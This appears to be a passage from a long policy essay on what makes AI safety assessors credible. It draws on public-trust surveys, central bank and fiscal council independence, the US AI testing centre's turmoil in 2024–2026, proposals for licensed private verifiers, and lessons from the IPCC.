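In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, private control of the data reduced trust by 20%, and by 27% when the result also suited the data's owner. Readers therefore consider whom a finding favors, but most of the loss came from private control itself. An assessor that publishes an unwelcome result about its own country's AI model can expect to gain some credibility, though perhaps much less than the theoretical models predict.

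### Whom people would trust to judge AI

None of these experimenters attributed a finding to an international body, but surveys show whether people like the idea of one and how national governments compare.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43% chose independent experts. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government 19%, and AI companies 15%. The low trust in AI companies is unwelcome to Anthropic, but the preference for independent experts fits its proposal for mandatory independent safety testing.

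In a Gallup poll, 72% of Americans said that independent experts should conduct safety tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for private auditors, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to direct testing by the government. However, "independent expert" is a flattering term that doesn't specify who pays the expert. The UK institute's staff are experts on a government payroll, and it isn't clear whether the public would see them as independent experts or as government testers.

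When people are asked to choose only between a government and a company, more trust the government, but many decline to choose. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government were in dispute over the safety of a new model (Verasight, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 30% of 1,690 American adults trusted the government more to determine whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

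Support for international bodies depends on how the question is worded. In Anthropic's survey, they came far behind independent experts. But when the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how it develops, Americans put "international scientific organizations" among their top choices. The word "scientific" may have helped. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, which is a different job from testing it. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked some form of governance, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, so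 shared institutions may appeal least to those who feel the rivalry most.

Pew Research Center (2025) found that outside the United States, trust in one's own country to regulate AI effectively ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). These are opinions about regulation, and *Conditional Values* (2026) warns against treating trust in regulators, companies and scientists as interchangeable. Still, an American or Chinese assessor probably starts with less goodwill abroad than a European one.

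Trust in a government's handling of AI can also shift with politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) documents a reversal in the United States, where by February 2026 Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Trust in an assessor inside the executive branch may shift in the same way, however good its tests are. In Britain, where the government has courted AI companies, the public worries about favouritism. TechRound reports polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers and 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

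### Readers with expertise and something to lose

Foreign ministries and AI laboratories have more expertise than most of these respondents, and more to lose by accepting a finding. A doctor who says that a hypothetical drug sounds promising does not have to prescribe it, so the experiments measure what people believe when nothing depends on their answer. They cannot show whether a company would accept an equally credible finding if that meant giving up a launch.

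Economists in the survey by Barrios and colleagues lost less trust than the public when they learned of a conflict of interest, although the loss was still large among those at the top of the profession. Scientists may also trust government funding more than the public trusts government. In a small poll by SciPinion, about 62% of scientists gave government-funded research one of the top two trust ratings, compared with 20% for research funded by private industry. Many scientists rely on government grants, however, so they are inclined to view government-funded research favorably.

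Experts can be partial to people like themselves. Economists who study competition between firms were more forgiving than financial economists when a paid expert witness wrote a paper about a similar antitrust case, but harsher when a financial consultant wrote about a trading strategy. Barrios and colleagues think that researchers admit bias more readily in others than in close colleagues. If engineers at AI companies behave the same way, they will trust a state assessor staffed by their former colleagues much more than one staffed by intelligence officers.

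## Legal and practical independence: central banks, fiscal councils and the American AI testing centre

Central banks and fiscal councils offer evidence from cases with more at stake, because dozens of governments have created them, given them different legal protections, and then had strong reasons to interfere. Their records show how closely independence in law matches independence in practice, which is visible in a government's conduct, such as whom it dismisses and what it allows to be published.

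### Central bank laws and dismissed governors

A government facing an election often wants lower interest rates than its central bank does, since cheap credit creates jobs before it raises prices. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, asked whether laws that make the central bank independent of the government hold inflation down. They read four decades of central bank laws from 72 countries and scored 16 provisions from 0 (no independence) to 1. A governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, a four-year term 0.25, and a term at the government's discretion 0. A law that allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scored 0.83, and one that let the executive dismiss the governor at will scored 0. A country's overall score was a weighted average, with half the weight on limits on lending to the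 government and a fifth on the provisions about the governor.

However, a central bank can be less independent in practice than in law. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors resigned when the government changed, and sometimes when only the finance minister did. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its governor. Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year, or one about every 13 months, while Iceland averaged 0.03, or one about every 33 years.

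Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence explained little, but turnover among central bank governors did predict inflation. Low turnover is weaker evidence of independence than high turnover is of its absence, because an obedient governor can keep the job for decades. *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* (Vuletin and Zhu, 2011) linked higher inflation to governors who left before their terms ended and were replaced by government allies.

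### Fiscal councils and budget forecasts

Fiscal councils are closer to AI assessors than central banks are, because they don't set interest rates or any other policy. They publish or check budget forecasts and say when the government's numbers look wrong.

Forecasts can be biased, or unbiased but still inaccurate. If a finance ministry predicts a deficit of 2% of national income three years running, and the deficits turn out to be 3%, 4% and 3%, its forecasts are biased, because they are too optimistic by 1.3 points on average. A ministry that is 2 points too optimistic one year and 2 points too pessimistic the next has no bias, but it is less accurate. A suspicious reader of an AI evaluation worries mostly about bias, while a company's engineers may worry just as much about accuracy.

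*Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Debrun and Kinda (2014), compared the features of 29 fiscal councils with the budget record. Better fiscal performance and more accurate forecasts were associated with operational independence from politics, a role in producing or publicly assessing forecasts, a strong presence in public debate, and explicit responsibility for monitoring the government's fiscal rules. A later IMF study, *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018), found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules. It called this evidence tentative because many councils were new and they differed considerably.

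### Which way the cause runs

These are correlations, and there is good reason to think that some of the causation runs backwards. Governors can lose their jobs because of high inflation, so a country's high inflation may explain its high turnover. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2008) used data on governors in 137 countries and found that high inflation did raise the chance of replacement. A third factor may also explain both independence and low inflation. Posen (1993) argued that countries with a financial sector strongly opposed to inflation get both an independent central bank and stable prices, and that the law adds little. Similarly, a finance minister who already forecasts honestly gives up less by creating a fiscal council, and so may be more willing to create one.

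Hungary's fiscal council had legal protection but lacked political support. Parliament created the council in 2008 and gave its three members nine-year terms. After the council criticised a new government's budget in 2010, the governing majority cut off its funding and dissolved its staff. The long terms did not help, because parliament could remove the protection it had written.

None of these studies measured whether anyone believed the institution. The closest measure is inflation, which depends partly on what firms and workers expect the central bank to do. For AI, the cautious inference is that a protective law is worth having, but doubters should look first at dismissals and publications. The law might still make interference more visible, because a minister who dismisses an official halfway through a fixed term has to do it openly and perhaps defend it in court.

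### The American centre at the end of 2024

The US Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes the institute's first year. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after their release. It published a pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November, and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. The Claude evaluation reported that testers had got around the model's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks. Publishing this went against the institute's own interests, since it was an American agency exposing a fault in an American product and it depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access.

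No statute required any of this. Officials had chosen to publish, and later officials could stop. Brookings described the institute as temporary and urged Congress to authorise it permanently, with nonpartisan technical staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with the two companies did not provide for public transparency. The agreements also did not cover every leading developer.

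### A small budget and two lost directors

When the Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025, it also refocused it toward "innovation" over "safety", in the words of Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The institute's funding did not grow. In an April 2026 letter about the next budget, members of the U.S. House (2026) noted that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the centre. That $10 million is about half a percent of NIST's budget. It is also about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

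In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, and replaced him within days. Accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still being onboarded, and that a department official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to go another way. Straight Arrow News attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in, partly out of dislike of Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

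The sudden reversal of Burns's appointment looks more like a political veto than a conflict-of-interest check, because Burns's career was already known beforehand. Still, Anthropic's competitors might reasonably have objected to putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing the company's products.

The replacement, Chris Fall, had been senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. Replacing a director who leaves early with an insider is roughly the pattern that Vuletin and Zhu found harmful in central banks, though Fall was qualified, having also directed the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said the appointment had always been interim, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held both jobs in November.

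Two departures in one year is more than twice Argentina's average rate in the central bank data. But one year is too short for a serious comparison, and if Fall's appointment really was temporary, only one of the two departures suggests interference.

| | End of 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | CAISSI |
| Protection in statute | None | None |
| Yearly funding | $10 million | $10 million |
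| Head | Permanent director | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Public reports | Evaluations of two leading American models | Halted in June, with exceptions for Chinese models |
| Reporting line | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, and informally the White House |

The centre's legal protection would score close to zero at both dates by the method Cukierman and colleagues used for central banks, but the government's treatment of the centre changed between those dates.

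### When and why the reports stopped

The centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. That month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation, according to Transformer. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The instruction probably dates from the first week of June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the Journal's account.

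The order itself does not mention the centre or forbid it to publish. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered". The three agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and must consult several officials, including NIST's director. Companies may give the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, but the order rules out any mandatory licence. The centre's silence therefore came from an instruction to one office, which another official could withdraw.

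The Journal's sources gave two explanations. One was fear that people could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The other was a contest inside the government, which Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had won. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House said publicly only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

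Security is a reasonable ground for withholding some results, but it does not explain the whole pattern. In July the centre still published assessments of two Chinese models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) both covered hacking ability. Officials may have thought that a warning was urgent because anyone could soon download the models, and that publishing it would reveal little that others could not find out. A reader in Beijing would still notice that the exceptions all concerned Chinese companies.

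Congress began raising questions in June, earlier than the August date given by the Associated Press. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help researchers and warn businesses off unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to justify by 1 September the removal of both directors, the deleted web pages and the blocked reports. Khanna also complained that the centre's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda. Members of both parties have therefore defended publication, but largely as a way to compete with China. That argument may win votes in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials another reason to discount what the centre publishes.

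The new testing rules are also secret. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed very little according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The government later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

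This makes the framework hard to criticise, even for people who aren't hostile to it, because outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one, or whether it was tested at all. This matters because the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Closer to the White House

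In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

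Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The public evidence so far shows that the government has muted the centre, but not that it has altered any findings. The benefits of being closer to the president remain a prediction, and the centre's allocation was still $10 million in early November.

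The two readings are compatible, because moving the centre closer to officials could make it both more useful to the president and less believable in Beijing, as the work of Cash and colleagues would suggest. Companies might prefer the new arrangement if it gave them one office to deal with, although OpenAI had asked in June for a stronger centre. Support from a single official is also fragile. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Cairncross left the White House in November, weeks after the plan to put the centre's officials under him became public.

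### What a statute could protect

Each of the American problems has a legal remedy, at least in theory. A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, would have made Burns's removal harder. But the Constitution limits Congress's power to grant such protection, and in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court struck it down for the single director of a consumer finance agency. Protection for the head of a small unit who answers to a higher official might be more likely to survive a court challenge, but Congress could not be sure that it would.

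A protected budget would mean several years of funding at once, or income from fees, so that the assessor doesn't have to please whoever sets its budget every year. A duty to publish would need exceptions for dangerous details, but it could still require a summary by a fixed date, with a written reason for every omission, so that readers at least know a report exists. The duty would have to cover both American and foreign models, or the government could keep publishing only the results it liked.

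If the assessor had the power to obtain models, it would no longer depend on companies' goodwill. The European AI Office has that power, but the June order expressly creates no equivalent. A draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill as part of a tendency to build oversight around the concerns of the leading developers.

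The bill that has advanced furthest deals mainly with the centre's legal status and budget. A House committee voted unanimously in June to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the authorised funds each year. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would slightly exceed the British budget, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew that proposal too. A permanent centre with twice the money would be more competent and perhaps harder to abolish, but neither change would stop a minister from dismissing its head or blocking its reports.

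### Private verifiers and who pays them

Another approach moves testing out of government to independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that check whether an AI system meets set standards. Kalkar and colleagues compare the American laws and bills that would create or use such bodies. They belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a larger role for outside evaluators, but readers can easily check the terms of the bills.

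| Measure | Status | Who must undergo assessment | Who approves the verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | State operations agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody; a pilot with up to five verifiers | State consumer protection department |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Not specified |
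| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Nobody | State attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | The US centre |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Commerce Department |

The voluntary schemes depend on incentives. In Connecticut, for instance, a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring audits, and its auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the companies.

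Both federal proposals would make a verifier's licence depend on the Commerce Department or the centre inside it. A department that can remove the centre's director could also pressure the private firms the centre licenses. The discussion draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which helps against companies that object to their work but not against a hostile licensing office. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to insulate the licensing body from politics, and note that it need not be part of government. For example, ABET, which has long accredited American engineering degrees, is a nonprofit.

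AI developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators, or invite them in on terms the developers set. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to a second agency if the first refused the top grade. Evaluators who want repeat business have a similar reason to be lenient. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access like that of employees, but disputes have already begun over what the evaluators may publish. Such access could make the tests much better, but it would not reassure a competitor or a foreign government if the company could still block the report.

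Kalkar and colleagues would break the link by having companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay the verifier for each job. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating contested tests, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto a repeat. If a company withheld information, "insufficient evidence" would be a valid published result. The nearest precedent is the board that oversees American company auditors, which collects fees that companies must pay by law. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related proposal for a single independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

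A trust that companies fund voluntarily is easier to set up, but it is also easier for them to leave short of money. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, and the trustees must consent before a member's contract ends. The board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has a more promising form of partial independence. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, and separate committees choose the research and review the results. When industry groups attacked two American studies that linked fine particles to early deaths, the institute had a team led by Daniel Krewski reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings. Neither funder could easily dismiss that result as the other side's work. An AI verifier funded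 by both the companies and the government might be as credible to both. But a Chinese laboratory would have no more reason to trust it, because both funders would be American.

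## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Foreign governments might trust a report more if they helped write it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked on that principle since 1988, when the UN's environment and weather agencies set it up. It synthesizes evidence, and its 195 member governments include both oil exporters and low-lying island states. The governments' role was partly a concession to a skeptical United States, which pushed for an intergovernmental body in part because some of its officials did not want to leave the subject to scientists who were already calling for a treaty.

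### How a report is made

A full assessment takes five to eight years and fills three main volumes, on the physical science, the impacts, and mitigation (limiting climate change). Governments first agree on an outline, then they and observer organisations nominate experts. The sixth assessment, completed in 2023, drew 2,858 nominations from 105 countries, according to *The Order of Scientific Assessment* (Hughes, 2024). A bureau of about 40 experts, elected by the governments, chooses the authors. Under the IPCC's rules (2013), the bureau should aim for a range of scientific views and regions, with at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more.

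Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review the second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it and help ensure that it is balanced. Authors answer the comments in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers once the report is final. A critic can therefore look up who objected to a passage and how the authors replied.

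Government delegates then meet, usually for a week, to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes these sessions from first-hand observation. The authors sit on a podium and respond to requests for changes. If a few countries object to a sentence, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many object, they form a contact group, co-chaired by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If the objectors won't yield, the panel can record their disagreement or delete the sentence.

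GERICS's *IPCC AR6 made easy* explains that IPCC authors decide whether a proposed amendment is scientifically correct, and Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?* describes this power as a veto. In practice, the authors are also under pressure to compromise. In 2014, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the final synthesis report. The philosopher John Broome, one of its authors, recalled that the delegates became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

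According to the IPCC (2024), governments "accept" the long report behind the summary as a whole. This means they regard it as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated its wording, as they do with the summary.

### Who pays

The panel's authors work unpaid, so their employers bear much of the cost. The panel's own budget is about $9 million a year, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. That is slightly less than Congress gives the American AI testing centre. The money comes from voluntary contributions and mostly pays for people from poorer countries to attend meetings.

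Each volume also has a technical support unit of five to ten staff, who coordinate the authors and manage the drafts. Two scientists lead each volume, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the developed country's government pays for the unit. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, written for the planners of a similar body on drug-resistant infections, Hughes finds that this arrangement has let the richer partner's scientific outlook and research contacts dominate. A rich government can gain influence over who does the work by funding a unit, though it cannot buy a finding this way.

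### What approval gains and what it costs

Once governments have approved a summary, they are expected not to dispute it in climate negotiations. In 2009 the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN summit that governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership" of it. In the models of persuasion, agreement between sources with opposed interests is especially convincing. When Saudi Arabia and a Pacific island state both accept a sentence, their agreement is somewhat convincing for this reason. However, the delegates have not measured anything themselves. Their silence shows that they found no objection worth pressing, which is weaker evidence than a second measurement.

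Approval also doesn't oblige governments to act. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

Because the summary needs government approval, governments can cut true statements from it, and the authors can't always stop them. The authors can, however, keep false statements out. The resulting bias comes from omission, so readers have good reason to believe what the summary contains but little reason to draw conclusions from what it leaves out.

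The best-known cuts came in April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the mitigation volume. The draft included a graph of greenhouse gas emissions that grouped countries by income. The 1992 climate convention had used a simpler division between developed countries, which took on the heavier obligations, and developing ones, which included both China and Chad. Grouping by income would separate those two and show how fast emissions were rising in upper-middle-income countries such as China. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several did not want the summary to favour one way of dividing obligations, so the graph was cut. De Pryck reports a similar conflict over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the previous climate treaty, had worked. Frustrated authors suggested that policymakers were now writing the summary meant for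 them.

The objectors had a reasonable point about the graph, because a choice of categories can suggest who is to blame. Suppose a country of 50 million people emits 100 million tonnes a year and a richer one of 10 million people emits 60 million. The first looks worse in a chart of totals, but an equally accurate chart of emissions per person would show the second emitting three times as much. *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014), by Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who helped write the same volume, makes a similar argument.

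The income data remained publicly available in the full report and its technical summary, so the governments made the evidence much less prominent but did not suppress it. Hughes (2024) found that officials and journalists widely use the Summary for Policymakers, while the full volumes circulate little outside research.

### The crisis of 2009 and 2010

In November 2009, weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one, the unit's director wrote of keeping two papers out of the next IPCC report. The report cited both, and British inquiries found no fabricated data, though they criticised the scientists for a lack of openness. The emails damaged the panel because of what they suggested about its authors. Hughes writes that they reinforced a belief that a few long-standing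 members controlled the process and shut out critics.

In January 2010 the IPCC had to express regret for an error in its 2007 impacts volume, which had put the likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 at "very high". The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors left the date in. Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, had also called an Indian government paper that doubted such rapid melting "voodoo science".

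The false date was in a chapter that governments had accepted as a whole, not in the summary they had approved line by line. One case proves little, but this one suggests that hostile readers can improve accuracy as well as remove awkward facts.

The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council reported in August 2010, and the panel carried out many of its recommendations over the next two years.

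| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| An executive committee to act between meetings, with some members from outside the panel | Created in 2011, but all its members hold posts in the panel |
| An executive director to run the secretariat | Not adopted |
| One term for the chair | Pachauri, already in a second term, stayed until 2015; the next chair served one |
| A policy on conflicts of interest | Adopted in 2011 |
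| Tighter control of review and of sources that are not peer-reviewed | New rules in 2011; newspapers and blogs are generally not acceptable sources |
| A communications strategy | First official strategy in 2012 |

The council also wanted authors to state numerical probabilities only where the evidence was strong enough. The panel revised its guidance on uncertainty and adopted a written procedure for investigating errors. It was slower to let outsiders into its leadership, although that change might have done the most to address the criticism that insiders ran it.

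### Whose trust came back

Governments kept using the panel, and when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited it to write the 1.5°C report. The invitation suggests they still trusted it, though they had no rival panel to ask. After the glacier affair, India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said his country could not depend on the IPCC alone, and India expanded its own climate assessments while remaining a member. This may have been better than a return to simply trusting the panel, because a government with its own scientists can check the panel's work.

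*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) found that trust in climate scientists fell in the United States after the emails, mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views, who were already inclined to doubt the scientists. *Communications* (Pearce and Lindemer, 2022) reports that acceptance of the basic science is now widespread even in America, and that opponents have moved on to the cost and effectiveness of climate policies. It is hard to say how much the reforms contributed, because the evidence for warming also grew stronger over those years. *Influence* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) notes that the panel's standing also differs between countries with different political cultures.

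### Too cautious or too careless

Some critics think consensus makes the reports understate risk. The 2007 summary projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but it left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which the models could not yet represent. *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that scientists' habits of restraint had led them to underpredict several effects of warming. Governments can add to this caution. De Pryck cites accounts of Saudi and American delegates stressing uncertainty in the panel's early years, and suggestions that governments weaken sentences with caveats and vague terms.

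The panel's defenders can reply that the 2007 summary disclosed what it had left out, and that the 2021 report included an unlikely case in which the sea rises by nearly two metres by 2100. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* covers research that found the summaries largely successful. Others can still exaggerate a cautious report. A British newspaper turned the 1.5°C report into a warning of "12 years" to prevent catastrophe, and activists took up the phrase. The IPCC issued no official clarification, according to Pearce and Lindemer.

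Roger Pielke Jr., who studies disasters and climate policy, calls the panel essential in The Honest Broker's *IPCC at the Crossroads* (2025) but argues that its quality may be slipping. His main example is a passage in the sixth assessment that cited one study showing a rise in American hurricane damage after adjusting for growth in wealth, and left out eight that found no such rise. He also found that five of the chapter's authors had written 70 of the 379 references in its section on tropical cyclones, and that the mitigation volume relied on a blog post despite the panel's rule against using blogs.

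The blog post is a plain breach of the rules. The hurricane example is also fair, although Pielke has a stake in it because he co-wrote four of the eight missing studies, and the disputed passage did first state that reliable records show no trend in American landfalls. The self-citations are harder to judge, because a panel that picks leading experts will end up with authors who wrote much of the literature. Pielke notes that the share of climate research the reports cite fell from over 60% in the first assessment to about 20% in the fifth. Authors have to choose from hundreds of thousands of papers, and readers have to trust their selection. An assessor that synthesises AI research will face the same problem.

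Some insiders also worry that governments accept the reports and then do too little. In 2022, three scientists proposed that researchers stop doing IPCC assessments until governments acted on them. Others replied that the bargain between science and society needed renegotiating but was not broken. *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025) draws on interviews with nine IPCC contributors and describes an "identity crisis", though it acknowledges that the sample was small and leaned towards senior men from rich countries.

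### What doubtful countries gain from taking part

Rich countries have always supplied a disproportionate number of authors. Hughes reports a survey of the governments' contact points in which only half of those from developing countries and former communist economies had nominated anyone for the fourth assessment, compared with over 90% of those from developed countries. Authors from poorer countries may also have less influence once selected, because the panel measures expertise partly by publications and citations, which favour people at English-speaking universities. Hughes heard comments that only half of an author team contributes meaningfully, and took the pause that followed to mean that the listener knew which half.

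Bert Bolin, the panel's first chair, thought that wider participation was necessary for its assessments to be believed, because many developing countries did not trust assessments they had played no part in. Comparative research by Cash, Clark and colleagues supports his view, finding that the early IPCC lacked legitimacy with these countries. *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), which they edited with Ronald Mitchell, draws on further cases and concludes that an assessment is better understood as a social process than as a published document. People who help frame the questions are more likely to find the answers relevant, and they learn how far to trust the methods. In the same book, Frank Biermann found that Indian experts and officials had regarded early global assessments as products of the rich world, and that broader participation made later ones more acceptable.

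Participation by doubters who bring data may make a report more accurate as well as more acceptable. Around 1990 an American estimate put methane emissions from India's rice fields at about 38 million tonnes a year. Indian scientists took their own field measurements and arrived at roughly a tenth of that.

These are case studies, and the causation is uncertain, because a country that has begun to accept the science may also send more scientists. Participation also does not guarantee that a country will stay. The United States left the panel despite having more influence over it than almost any other country.

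### The American withdrawal

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of the IPCC and 65 other international organisations, complaining that they wasted money and no longer served American interests, Gript reports. This objection concerns the panel's usefulness, so better procedures would probably not have resolved it. About 50 American scientists were still working as IPCC authors and reviewers in the spring, according to Inside Climate News, and a group of American universities now nominates experts through the AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*.

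The lost American funding is harder to replace. The IPCC (2026) reported that it spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million. The fund had been shrinking before the United States formally withdrew, because American contributions had stopped and other countries gave unevenly. The country's absence from the panel's March meeting in Bangkok left room for European countries and China to play larger roles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026).

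A separate dispute, over when the next reports should appear, has done at least as much harm. Since 2024 governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on a date. Many want all three volumes in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, and a Pacific envoy called the delay a "travesty". Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among those that want some volumes to come later. Supporters of a later date argue that the faster schedule would leave less than three years for the work and would politicise the science, according to Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026).

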